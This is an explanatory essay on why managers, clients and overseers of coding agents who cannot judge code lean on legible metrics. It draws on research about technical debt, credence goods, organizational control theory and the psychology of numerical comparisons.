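# Why Evaluators Who Cannot Judge Code Rely on Simple Metrics for Software Work

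## What an evaluator can and cannot see in software work

Evaluating software work means judging how well a person or an AI system has written or changed a program. Managers do it when deciding on a programmer's raise, clients when deciding whether to pay a contractor, and investors when valuing a start-up's engineering team. A growing number of people also do it when they oversee coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human direction. Some of these evaluators have written software for decades, but many cannot read code and have to judge it by whatever else they can see.

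### One feature, written twice

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to enter a discount code at checkout. Two programmers, Clara and Tom, each build the feature. Clara's version is a clean change of 200 lines, with the price calculation in one place. Tom's is a tangled change of 900 lines. He copied the calculation into the checkout page, the mobile app, the receipt, the sales report and the refund form, and adjusted each copy by hand. In the demonstration of each version, the owner types in a code and the price drops by ten percent, as it should.

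Clara and Tom both work in the shop's codebase, which is all the source code for its software. They save their work as commits, each a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a short note. When the feature seems ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those commits into the shared codebase. In code review, another developer reads the proposal and either approves it or asks for changes. Automated tests are small programs that run a piece of the code and check the result, for instance that a ten percent discount turns a $50 basket into $45. Deployment releases the new version to customers. A defect, or bug, is a fault that makes software behave wrongly, even if no one has encountered it yet.

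The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the technical debt metaphor to explain to his boss why the team kept reorganizing a program called WyCash. In a video with a transcript on Amara, he recalls choosing a financial comparison because WyCash was financial software. Shipping early code is like taking out a loan, the extra effort it adds to later changes is the interest, and a rewrite is the repayment. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) adds that the debt only matters if somebody later changes the part of the system that carries it. Tom's five copies add no work as long as the shop never changes its pricing again.

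### What anyone can see

Without any training, the owner can try the feature, check whether it arrived on the promised date, and count lines of code, commits, and passed tests. Tom wrote 900 lines and Clara wrote 200, and both versions passed all their tests. None of these checks favors Clara, and if the owner takes lines of code as a sign of effort, she will rank Tom first.

The software writer Martin Fowler separates external quality from internal quality, a distinction he credits in *Tradable Quality Hypothesis* to the programmer Kent Beck. Users can perceive external quality, such as a pleasant interface or the absence of crashes, but not internal quality, which is mostly a matter of how the code is organized. In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), an essay for readers who do not program, Fowler imagines two flight-delay apps that look and behave alike. One has well-organized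 code and costs $10, while the other has messy code and costs $6. On the day of purchase, a customer has no reason to pay the extra $4.

*Technical debt and agile software development practices and processes* (2021) similarly describes a "landscape" with new features and defects at its visible end, and weak architecture, complicated code, missing tests and missing documentation at its mostly invisible end. The problems at the invisible end pile up because people do not know they are there.

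### What takes expertise

An experienced developer who opened Tom's pull request would probably notice the repeated price calculation within minutes. Security flaws can be harder to spot, and they rarely show in a working demonstration.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site. They accepted only submissions that worked. They instructed about half the freelancers to store users' passwords securely and left security out of the others' instructions. Excluding one freelancer who suspected a study, 17 of the 21 without the security instruction stored passwords insecurely in their first submission, compared with 8 of the 21 who had it. The sample is small and comes from a single hiring platform, but the difference is large. A client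 who tested the site by registering an account would have noticed nothing wrong in any of these cases.

Inspecting software more closely helps only if the evaluator can interpret what she finds. The researchers played a client who knew little about security. When a freelancer stored passwords as plain text, they asked for secure storage and then accepted anything that looked scrambled. Three of the 18 freelancers who got this request responded with Base64, an encoding that hides the password from view but that anyone can reverse without a key. One of them explained that the clear password was no longer visible.

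Coding agents leave their users in much the same position. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of a project. Six agents then rewrote the code from specifications that described only what the software should do. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and whether a real attack on the running program succeeded. The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the highest rate of code that was both working and secure was 25.1%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. For every agent, roughly two-thirds or more of the working solutions failed on security.

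Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted one write files outside its folder. Importing a few documents would not reveal this flaw. Their tasks all come from places where earlier code had a known vulnerability, and the selection favored difficult cases, so the results should not be generalized to the security of everyday code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports separate tests in which more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote also contained exploitable flaws.

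### What only time shows

Six months later, the shop decides that discount codes should no longer apply to sale items. Clara changes one rule in her version, but whoever has inherited Tom's updates four copies of the calculation and forgets the refund form, which now refunds some customers the wrong amount. An expert could have predicted this kind of trouble from the code, but nobody could have known on the day of the demonstration whether the shop would ever need the change or how much the trouble would cost.

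One way to measure how easy code is to change is to time developers who did not write it as they change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-part experiment that did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first part, developers added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, new developers extended those solutions without AI. The AI users finished the first task 30.7% faster at the median, which an evaluator could have measured without reading any code. Testing whether their code would be harder to change later required the second group of developers. Neither completion time nor code quality differed significantly in that part. The experiment used tools from late 2024 and largely predates coding agents, so it does not settle what happens with agents today. It is still a useful check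 on the assumption that fast work always causes problems later.

Records from commercial projects point to substantial costs where code is poor. Tornhill and Borg (2022), in *Code Red*, compared 30,737 files in 39 codebases. The files with the worst quality scores had an average of 3.7 reported defects each, against 0.25 for healthy files, or about 15 times as many. Resolving an issue in the worst files took 124% longer on average. There are reasons to hold these numbers loosely:

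- The quality score is a product of CodeScene, the company where Tornhill worked, and the codebases belonged to its customers.
- Only 350 files fell into the worst group.
- The comparison cannot show which way causation runs. Bad code may breed defects, but a long run of defects and hurried repairs may also make code bad, as Tornhill and Borg themselves point out.

*Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), a follow-up with data from 79 projects, again found that development was faster in better code overall, although the lowest-scoring files were not the slowest to work on.

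Fowler asked skilled developers he knew how soon poor code slows a team down, and they told him within weeks. He acknowledges that this is opinion, because he knows of no way to measure how much functionality a team delivers. Even if the developers are right, the shop's owner will see only that new features arrive late. Wiese describes business managers in the same position. They know about the deadline they imposed and see the missed dates and system failures that follow, but they do not see the technical debt in between, so they cannot connect the deadline to the later problems.

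### The expertise gap and legible metrics

The expertise gap is the difference between what a worker knows about the quality of their work and what the evaluator can judge. Tom knows that he copied the calculation five times, but the owner does not, and she might not see why it mattered if he told her. Workers can also be wrong about their own work. One freelancer in the password study believed that MD5, a badly outdated method, made stored passwords almost impossible to compromise, so a client who learned everything that freelancer knew would have been just as mistaken.

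A legible metric is a number that someone without expertise in the work can read, compare and report, such as lines of code, deployments per week or tests passed. The idea of legibility comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments simplify the societies they rule so that distant officials can count and manage them. His Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) gives the example of a French tax on windows and doors. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking around it, until peasants started building with as few openings as possible. Scott thinks large companies simplify in the same way, except that their simplification has to be profitable.

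Measures that are easy to understand can also be useful. *Stakeholder Criteria in Technical Debt Decision-Making* (2026), which examines how people in software projects decide whether to take on or repay technical debt, treats evidence such as recurring incidents and cost-benefit estimates as a way to make invisible debt "legible and defensible". A developer who can show the owner that pricing changes take five times longer than they used to has a better chance of getting time for a rewrite than one who complains about messy code. The number helps because it tracks something the owner cares about and could not otherwise see. Many other numbers are just as easy to read but much less closely related to what she wants.

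### Software as a credence good

Economists call something a credence good if a buyer may be unable to judge its quality even after buying it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, adding to an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. Clothes are a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer finds out how good it is by drinking it. A car repair is a credence good, because the customer may know that the car runs and still not know whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) names the provision of software programs as a prime example, along with repairs and medical treatment. An earlier survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), makes the same comparison in its title.

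The seller of a credence good can do too little, do more than the buyer needs, or charge for work that never happened. The shop's owner could get a checkout with no protection against someone guessing codes by the thousand, a system built for a million customers when she has 400, or a bill for three weeks when the job took one. Some evidence from medicine suggests that sellers treat informed buyers differently. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

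They also ran a laboratory market with 936 participants to see what keeps sellers honest. Making sellers liable for insufficient quality had a large effect. Letting buyers verify which quality they had received made little difference, although in theory it should have worked as well as liability. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. The experiment did not involve software, so its results are only suggestive here. Still, a buyer who can confirm what she received may not know whether it was what she needed, as with the owner who counts Tom's 900 lines.

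The comparison only partly fits software. Customers experience external quality by using the product, and some internal problems eventually become visible. The owner could also pay another developer to read the code, if she can tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

Evaluators differ in what they can do about this gap. A manager may have a trusted senior developer to ask, while an investor may have only an hour and a set of slides. The overseer of a coding agent may receive more code in a day than anyone could read in a week, and often relies on automated tests to grade it. It is not obvious that lack of expertise pushes these people toward simple metrics. Experts also count things when forty pull requests are waiting, and a large company may want comparable figures no matter how much its managers know about code. An evaluator who cannot judge the work might also ignore the numbers and rely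 on close supervision, or on hiring people she trusts. The effects of a metric depend on how it is used, since a line count that puts Tom ahead of Clara could sit harmlessly on a dashboard or decide which of them gets the raise.

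## How a manager's lack of expertise changes the choice of controls

The shop's owner has three broad ways to get good work out of Clara and Tom. She can observe and direct how they work (behavior control), measure and reward what they deliver (outcome control), or hire people whose training and professional standards she trusts and mostly leave them to it (clan control). Real managers mix the three. If a lack of expertise pushes evaluators toward simple metrics, managers who know less about software should rely more on outcome control. Theory gives good reasons to expect this, but the evidence from actual software projects only partly supports it.

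### Ouchi's four workplaces

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, explained when each kind of control can work. A manager, on this account, can measure only what employees do and what results from it. Measuring behavior is useful if she understands how the work produces results, because then she knows what to look for. Measuring results is useful if she can do it with reasonable precision. Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

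| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Process well understood | Behavior or outcome control (Apollo program) | Behavior control (tin can plant) |
| Process poorly understood | Outcome control (fashion boutique) | Clan control (research laboratory) |

In Ouchi's example of a tin can plant, the manager knows exactly which steps turn metal into cans. Although anyone could inspect the cans, she doesn't need to, because the plant will produce proper cans if the workers and machines follow those steps.

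The owner of a high-fashion boutique has the opposite problem. She can't say what makes a good dress buyer, so she has no rules to enforce. But she can still compare her buyers by their sales, profit margins, how fast their stock turns over and how much the shop marks down their leftover dresses.

Managers of the Apollo moon program could use either kind of control. They could specify every step of the trip, and they could clearly tell whether the capsule had reached the moon and returned. Ouchi expects managers with this choice to take the cheaper option. A single failure would have been prohibitively expensive for Apollo, so hundreds of ground controllers watched every step.

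Neither kind of control works in a corporate research laboratory. No manager can write rules that lead to a discovery, and people may not fully appreciate one for ten or even fifty years. The laboratory instead recruits a few people whose long schooling has taught them what good science is, and it reinforces those values through seminars, society meetings and journal articles. Ouchi argues that an organization that can measure neither behavior nor results has little besides such rituals to work with, though they can look quaint or even wasteful to outsiders.

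### Where software falls

Ouchi presents the two conditions largely as features of the work. In software they also depend on who is looking.

A senior developer knows how a discount feature ought to be built. She can notice Tom copying the price calculation while he works, and she can judge the finished code by reading it. This puts her fairly close to the Apollo case for a routine feature like this one, but she is closer to the research laboratory when the task is to design a system that has to last ten years, because even an expert will wait years to find out whether the design was good.

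The shop's owner could sit next to Tom all day without learning much, because she doesn't know which steps lead to good code. This largely limits her behavior control to crude checks, such as whether he is at his desk. Her other options depend on how well she thinks she can measure results. If she takes the working demonstration and the passed tests to be the result, she will manage her programmers the way the boutique owner manages her buyers. If she realizes that much of the result is invisible or years away, her position is more like that of someone running a laboratory.

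A boutique's sales and margins are close to what its owner wants, which makes them better measures than the usual software metrics. Lines of code, for example, are not the goal of someone who opens an online shop. Ouchi warned that when managers cannot measure precisely, controls based on measurement will probably "systematically reward a narrow range of maladaptive behavior", and that organizations in this position may do better with clan control.

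The framework therefore allows for two responses to a lack of expertise, and only one of them involves metrics. The other, clan control, requires the owner to pick the right people, which is hard if she can't tell whether a confident programmer is also a good one. She could rely on degrees, references or the opinion of a developer she already trusts. Clan control also works poorly when turnover is high, because newcomers need time to absorb the group's standards.

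Informal controls are easy to miss. Ouchi describes eager young managers who conclude that no controls exist and start installing some, then run into informal ones that were already working well. A non-expert who takes over a good software team could easily make this mistake. She may watch two developers argue for an hour about where a calculation belongs and think they have produced nothing.

### Paying someone who knows more than you do

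Economists have a separate argument for outcome control, which starts from a puzzle about pay. Pay that depends on results also depends on luck, and most people want compensation for that risk. Standard theory therefore predicts less performance pay where results are more uncertain. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this prediction. Of eleven studies of executives and stock options, three found the predicted pattern, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop, found the opposite pattern.

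Prendergast argues that uncertainty also makes it harder for the boss to know what the worker should be doing. He imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions itself, checks that its manager there carries them out and pays him a salary. It knows very little about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the manager there and ties his pay to the project's profit. Otherwise, he could use his freedom to do whatever he liked best.

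In a simple model, a worker can spend his time on one of several tasks, which differ in value. Only he knows the values. He has a favorite task, which gives him a small private benefit B. The manager can pay him for effort, which costs mₑ to monitor, or for output, which costs a larger amount m_y to measure. If she pays for effort and lets him choose the task, he picks his favorite regardless of its value. If she pays for output, he picks the most valuable task.

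Suppose there are two tasks, and their values come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the better of the two is then worth σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than a task picked blindly. Paying for output is the better choice when

σ/√π > (m_y − mₑ) + B/2.

The left side is what the manager gains from the worker's knowledge. The right side is the extra cost of measuring output, plus the enjoyment the worker can expect to give up.

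Suppose Tom could spend a month either speeding up the checkout or rewriting the refund form, and the owner has no idea which is worth more. If σ is $10,000, his knowledge is worth about $5,600 to her. Measuring his output might cost $2,000 more than checking that he is busy, so if B is negligible, she should let him choose and pay him for results. If σ is only $3,000, his knowledge is worth about $1,700, and she should pay him for his time. A third possible task would raise the value of his knowledge to about $2,500 and make output pay worthwhile again. For this reason, Prendergast expects more output pay in complex jobs, as long as there is a good overall measure of performance.

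The owner could also ask Tom which task is worth more. Prendergast finds that such communication makes output pay worthwhile less often but doesn't remove the case for it. Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, models a worker who knows more than his manager about how his actions affect her, and reaches a more mixed recommendation. Pay based on inputs exposes the worker to the least risk, but only pay based on output encourages him to use his knowledge efficiently, so the best contract generally uses both.

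Prendergast's argument for rewarding results assumes that a manager who doesn't know what the worker should do can still measure the results reliably. He calls this assumption critical. He gives the example of surgeons who are rewarded for low mortality and respond by avoiding risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice this in routine operations but might not in experimental surgery, so the measure is least trustworthy where the manager most needs it. If this effect is strong enough, the conclusion can reverse, and the manager may do better to pay for inputs in uncertain settings.

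An evaluator who can't read code is often in this worse position. She doesn't know what Tom should be doing, and she can't tell a good measure of his output from a bad one. Output pay encourages him to use everything he knows to raise whatever she measures. That works very well if she measures profit over several years, but if she measures lines of code, it encourages him to write more lines even when they don't improve the software.

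The evidence for the basic mechanism comes mostly from franchising, where a shop's operator keeps much of the profit instead of drawing a salary. Prendergast lists eight studies on whether companies franchise more when supervision is difficult, for instance because an outlet is far from headquarters, and all eight found that they do. But a company 500 miles from a restaurant still knows how to run one, so these studies are better evidence about expensive supervision than about supervisors who don't understand the work.

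### What sponsors and clients do in practice

The most direct test in software comes from Kirsch (1996), in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, which took the sponsor's own knowledge of systems development into account. A sponsor is the person on whose behalf a project runs. Kirsch surveyed 96 participants in 32 projects about four kinds of control. They were behavior, outcome and clan control, plus self-control, in which people set their own goals and keep track of their own work. The results were as follows:

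- Behavior control depended on how closely sponsors monitored behavior in combination with how much they knew about systems development.
- Outcome control depended on how closely sponsors monitored behavior and how measurable the outcomes were.
- Self-control depended on how measurable the outcomes were and how much the sponsor knew.
- Clan control was not related to any of these factors.

This supports the thesis only in part. The sponsor's knowledge helped explain the use of behavior control, which fits Ouchi's idea that watching people is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the work. But the thesis also implies that less knowledgeable sponsors turn to outcome control, and knowledge was not among the factors that explained its use. Sponsors who know little may overestimate how measurable software is, in which case their ignorance would affect the choice of controls indirectly,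 but this is speculation.

The study is also old and fairly small, with about three respondents per project. And outcome control is broader than reliance on simple metrics. A sponsor who reasonably requires the payroll system to pay everyone correctly by March is using outcome control.

In a later study, *Controlling information systems development projects*, Kirsch and colleagues (2002) collected questionnaires from 69 pairs of business clients and project leaders. They wanted to see whether earlier findings applied to clients, who usually know less about systems development than the professionals they work with. The results for behavior and outcome control were largely consistent with earlier research, but the choice of informal controls needed more explanation. Clients' lack of a technical background did not appear to make them choose controls by an entirely different logic.

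People also rarely rely on a single kind of control. In four case studies, Kirsch (1997), in *Portfolios of Control Modes and IS Project Management*, found that both technical managers and the future users of a system combined formal and informal controls, many of which overlapped. They did this partly by selecting from formal controls that already existed. Managers may therefore use some metrics simply because the company already had them.

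None of these findings shows which controls lead to better software. Henderson and Lee (1992), in *Managing I/S Design Teams*, studied 41 teams that designed information systems. In the high-performing teams, managers exercised strong control over the process, and team members exercised strong control over outcomes. A non-expert manager who sets numerical targets and leaves the process alone does nearly the reverse. Without technical knowledge, a manager would struggle to control the process the way the managers of those teams did. But the study found only a correlation, and managers may find it easier to guide a team that is already doing well.

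In contrast, the more recent *Achieving Desired Project Outcomes with Control Modes amidst Technical Uncertainty* reports that outcome and clan control helped projects developing innovative technology, while behavior control and self-control had no significant effect. The two results may be compatible. When the technology is new, even a technically strong manager may not know which steps to insist on, and Ouchi would then expect behavior control to fail for her too. The studies also looked at different kinds of success, since the newer one considered internal efficiency and the psychological effects on project members.

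Outsourcing is a useful comparison because many clients hire an outside firm for expertise they lack. In *Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects*, Tiwana and Keil (2009) compared 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones, each at a different organization. Clients attempted more control in outsourced projects than managers did in internal ones, but control improved performance only in the internal projects.

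Tiwana and Keil explain this by separating attempted control from realized control. People attempt control because they worry about what the other side might do, but success depends on having the information and social relationships that control requires. A client can demand weekly reports and sign off every milestone without understanding the reports. The researchers in the password study played such a client when they accepted Base64 as secure storage.

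Outsourcing is an imperfect proxy for a lack of expertise. Some clients outsource work that they understand well, and a contractor may also have different interests or work under a rigid contract. Still, the result suggests that adding controls is a poor substitute for being able to use them. It also complicates the idea that evaluators without expertise settle for a few simple numbers, because some of them seem to add every control they can think of.

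### Executives and developers

If non-experts prefer simple metrics, people further from the code should like them more. A survey by the research firm Forrester seems to show this for the DORA metrics, which measure how quickly and reliably a team releases software. Forrester's *Development Team Success* reports that about one in five top executives at agile organizations, which develop software in short cycles, treated these metrics as a primary measure of success. Among individual contributors, who manage nobody, the share was closer to one in fifty.

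Forrester's interpretation is close to the thesis: executives want a measure because they find it hard to tell whether a project is productive, while developers can see for themselves who on the team is productive. This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because Forrester sells advice to business leaders and its figures describe people's roles, which are a rough guide to their expertise. A chief technology officer may have written code for twenty years and still want figures to justify her decisions to a board. Some developers may never have thought about the DORA metrics.

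Other answers in the survey suggest that executives look beyond what is easy to see. They were about twice as likely as individual developers to think about security, which a working demonstration rarely reveals. They also thought that sales and client retention should count toward a development team's success. These measures are as easy to understand as any, and they are much closer to the purpose of the business than the number of releases. Developers did not always have a better standard in mind. At non-agile organizations, about one in six individual contributors said they didn't know what success means for a development team.

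### How technical a manager needs to be

Microsoft's engineers mostly consider other qualities more important in a manager than technical skill. For *What Makes a Great Manager of Software Engineers?*, Kalliamvakou, Bird and colleagues interviewed 37 engineers and managers at the company, then ran a larger survey that drew 563 responses. Respondents rated 15 attributes of great managers on a ten-point scale. Maintaining a positive working environment came first, with an average of 9.05, and being technical came 14th, with 7.84. Given two candidates for a management job, 75% of respondents chose the one with excellent social skills and average technical skills over the one with the reverse.

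This is evidence against the idea that managers need technical brilliance, but it is weaker evidence about managers who can't judge code at all. Both candidates in the hiring question were technically competent. Microsoft also usually promotes engineers to management for their technical excellence, so many respondents may never have worked for a manager without it, and people tend not to rank something highly when everyone around them has it. Even so, a score of 7.84 is not low, and Kalliamvakou and colleagues conclude that managers need sufficient technical knowledge, though not excellence.

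The interviews also show that a good manager uses that knowledge to ask questions, spot flaws and notice when someone is about to create a problem for later. But she leaves most technical decisions to the engineers, much as Prendergast's construction company leaves decisions to its manager in Armenia. One manager described how his team had turned an engineer's hobby project into a product. The engineer had wanted to make quick progress, and the team was now fixing the resulting technical debt. The manager still encouraged such experiments, but only with some checks on quality. Someone who can't recognize technical debt would have trouble deciding what those checks should be.

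Research on other occupations puts more weight on the boss's competence. Using American and British data, *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) found that a supervisor's technical competence was the strongest predictor of a worker's job satisfaction. Among workers who stayed in the same job, satisfaction also tended to rise when the supervisor's competence rose. However, much of the information about supervisors came from the workers themselves, and people who are happy at work may rate their boss more highly. The findings also conflict less with the Microsoft study than they appear to, because engineers can think that a competent manager doesn't need to be brilliant and still be miserable under an incompetent one.

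Both studies are about what makes a good boss, and neither compares the controls that more and less technical managers choose. In the Microsoft interviews, interviewees thought that a technical manager would judge engineers' work more fairly and might be more alert to quality problems. One engineer said it is easy to tell when a manager isn't technical, because when he explains his plan and how long it will take, the manager can't say whether he needs help or parts from another team.

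## Why numbers appeal to people who cannot judge the work

A manager who can't tell whether an engineer's plan makes sense can still tell that 30 is more than 20. This is the obvious reason non-experts like numbers, and psychologists have found some support for it, though the details are more complicated. Managers also turn to numbers when they have to justify a decision to others, or when they are responsible for more work than they can review. Those two reasons apply just as much to managers who understand code.

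### What people can judge without a comparison

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the bigger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more than those shown the bigger one. That second difference could have been chance on its own, but the reversal was clear.

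Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that people who see only one option give less weight to attributes they can't judge without a comparison, and more weight to attributes they can. A student who sees a single dictionary, for example, probably can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but she knows that a torn cover is bad. She therefore gives less weight to the number of entries, even though it is arguably the most important fact about the dictionary. So the hypothesis doesn't imply that people will trust any figure they see.

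In another experiment, Hsee asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 from the students' own university and had written 10 KY programs in the last two years. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates leaned toward paying the experienced one more. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with good grades offered clearly more. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their university but had little idea how much experience 10 or 70 programs represented.

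Hsee suspected that the difference depends on how much the evaluator knows about an attribute, especially its range of values. He tested this with CD players that differed in capacity and in a measure of sound distortion. Students knew that less distortion was better, but those who saw only one player still offered more for the one that held more CDs. When he told students that most players had distortion between .002% and .012%, they preferred the player with the better sound whether they saw one or both. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with similar reversals. In the current version of the theory, three things make an attribute easy to evaluate: seeing the options together, knowing the range of possible values, and having an innate sense of the scale, as people do for temperature.

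If a tool gives Tom's code a complexity score of 14, a senior developer may know whether that is high, but the shop's owner doesn't. She does know that passing all 40 tests is better than failing some and that three days late is worse than on time. Because she lacks expertise, she will probably rely on numbers with an obvious good end and bad end, which may not be the ones that matter most. In a later experiment by Hsee (1998), people who judged sets of dinnerware separately preferred 24 intact pieces to 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24.

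Seeing Clara's and Tom's work side by side would help the owner less than it helped the dictionary buyers, because the buyers knew that more entries are better. The owner would see that 900 lines is more than 200, but she wouldn't know which is better.

### The extra weight of a number

People seem to favor an attribute given as a number over one that isn't, even when they can evaluate both equally well. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) call this quantification fixation and test it in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants.

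In one of them, 2,000 people imagined being managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. The first engineer had a 95% likelihood of advancing through the ranks and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company. The second had an 80% likelihood of advancing and a 90% likelihood of staying. Some groups saw both likelihoods as numbers, some saw both in words, and some saw one of each. The researchers explained exactly what the words meant, for instance that "almost certain" was 95%, so every group had the same information.

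| How participants saw the likelihoods | Share who promoted the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Only advancement as a number | 44.2% |
| Only retention as a number | 21.8% |

It made no significant difference whether both likelihoods were words or both were numbers. The distortion came from mixing the two, as usually happens in software. A manager may know that one programmer closed 31 tickets last month and that a colleague calls the other's code "pleasant to work with".

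The effect also appeared when participants had money at stake. Chang and colleagues had 1,000 people each hire an online worker and paid each participant five cents for every trivia question their worker had answered correctly. Participants saw each candidate's scores in a math game and in a game about angles, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. When the math score was the number, 66.5% chose the candidate who was better at math, compared with 54.5% when the angles score was the number. Math scores predicted trivia performance better, so people who saw the angles score as a number earned about 6% less than those who saw the math score as a number.

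Chang and colleagues think numbers appeal to people mainly because they are easy to compare. In an experiment about funding public parks, they replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68. With the round scores, 84.1% of participants chose the project with the greater benefit when benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward scores, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so showing benefit as a number no longer made people more likely to choose that project. In a separate test, they found no sign that people take a number to mean that an attribute is important.

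Among 602 American adults who chose a charity to receive a donation, those who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to their appeal, and actual mathematical ability made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with the idea that numbers mainly attract people who don't understand what they are judging. A finance director who loves spreadsheets could be more susceptible than a shop owner who avoids them, even if neither can read code.

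None of these experiments compared experts with novices, and in all of them the words or pictures were designed to be about as informative as the numbers. An evaluator who can't read code often has to weigh a number against a developer's warning that she can't assess. The number probably carries even more weight in that situation, but the experiments haven't shown this.

### Having to convince someone else

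Suppose the shop hires an experienced engineering manager, who reads both versions of the discount feature and wants to give Clara the raise. Tom objects that he wrote more code and that his tests passed too. The owner asks why Clara should get it, but "his price calculation is in five places" doesn't mean much to her. The manager will probably look for a number, although she doesn't need one to make up her own mind.

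*Organizational Control* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975) found signs of this in a study of employees across five levels of hierarchy. Behavior control and outcome control were independent and had different causes, although earlier writers had treated them as substitutes, with more of one reducing the need for the other. Managers used behavior control when they understood the work, as Ouchi later recommended. They used outcome control when they needed to provide evidence of performance that other people would accept.

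This may be why the sponsor's knowledge didn't help explain outcome control in Kirsch's later survey of software projects. If managers measure results largely because someone above them asks for proof, teaching them to program would not necessarily make them stop. Ouchi and Maguire's evidence is only suggestive, though, because task characteristics and other individual-level factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the controls they studied.

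The historian Theodore Porter made a broader version of the argument in his book *Trust in Numbers*. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes quantification as a "technology of distance". Members of a close-knit group can rely on shared, unspoken knowledge, but strangers who don't trust one another need rules and figures that anyone can check. Porter thinks experts adopt strict numerical rules mostly when they are too weak to defend using their own judgment.

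American accountants are one of Porter's examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that accounts are often misleading without interpretation and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's judgment. In 1941 the accountant Walter Wilcox was still complaining that costs "give a false impression of accuracy", according to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024). The profession mostly lost this argument. Regulators worried that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, and the accountants set up their own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything. Porter adds that very few shareholders know how to read the audited accounts they receive. Apparently a number can reassure people who don't understand it, as long as they believe somebody had to follow rules to produce it.

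His other main example is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. From 1936, federal law allowed a flood-control project to go ahead only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Electric utilities and railroads, which disliked government competition, sent representatives to Congress to attack the calculations. The Corps then fought with the Bureau of Reclamation over which agency should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. The public fight lasted more than a decade and helped persuade the government to adopt uniform methods.

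Both agencies knew how to build dams, but neither would accept the other's judgment, so they needed a common number. More expertise on either side would not have ended the dispute. Similarly, two senior developers with different views on a redesign may agree to settle the disagreement by measuring how long each version takes to load.

Porter does give some attention to the expertise gap. He cites the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who wrote in 1885 that hereditary aristocrats had little need for statistics because they had grown up learning to govern. Officials who rose to high office without practical experience could partly make up for this with statistics, though Le Play considered them a poor substitute for deep understanding. Le Play's view of aristocrats was generous, but his description of the inexperienced official closely fits an executive who takes over a software department.

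These historical cases show how distrust can lead people to rely on numbers, but not how often it does. They also suggest that the expertise gap can matter even when the manager is an expert. The shop's engineering manager understands the code, but the metric is for the owner and perhaps Tom, who do not take her word for it.

### Too much work to look at

Large organizations have another reason to count things. Ouchi studied 78 retail department store companies and found that larger ones used output measures more for control. Size seemed to have this effect through the structure that comes with it, which includes more levels of management, more separate departments, and differences in how similar the tasks are within a department. Structure and the kind of customers a company served together accounted for about a third of the variation in control.

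Department stores have a natural measure in their sales, so the result may not apply neatly to software, but the underlying problem does. Ouchi observed that each department in a large company develops its own jargon, which is efficient for insiders and hard for anyone else to follow. He described the accounting system as the smallest set of symbols that means something to every part of the organization. A newcomer can learn to read it quickly, whereas the unwritten traditions of a place like the U.S. Senate take years to learn. But accounts leave a lot out, and no accounting measure fully captures how a department is doing.

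An executive with 60 software teams faces the same tradeoff. Reviewing each team's code for just one hour a month would take her 60 hours, and she would still have to compare a payment system with a mobile game. Even if she were a brilliant programmer, she couldn't do this well, and her expertise would have gaps. Someone who has spent 20 years on databases may be a poor judge of graphics code. She can add up deployments across teams, unlike opinions about architecture.

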